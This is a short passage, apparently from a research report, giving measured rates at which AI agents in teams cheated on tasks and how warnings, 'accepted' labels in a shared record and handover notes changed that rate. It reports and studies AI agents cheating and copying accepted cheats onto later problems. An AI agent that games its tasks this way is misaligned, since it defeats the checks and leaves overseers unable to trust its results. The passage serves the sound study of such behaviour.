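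More communication therefore spread the cheating or limited it, depending on what the agents sent. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. Warnings worked much less well when the record labeled a cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

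The habit sometimes carried over to new work. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, so most of the effect disappeared without the original exchange.
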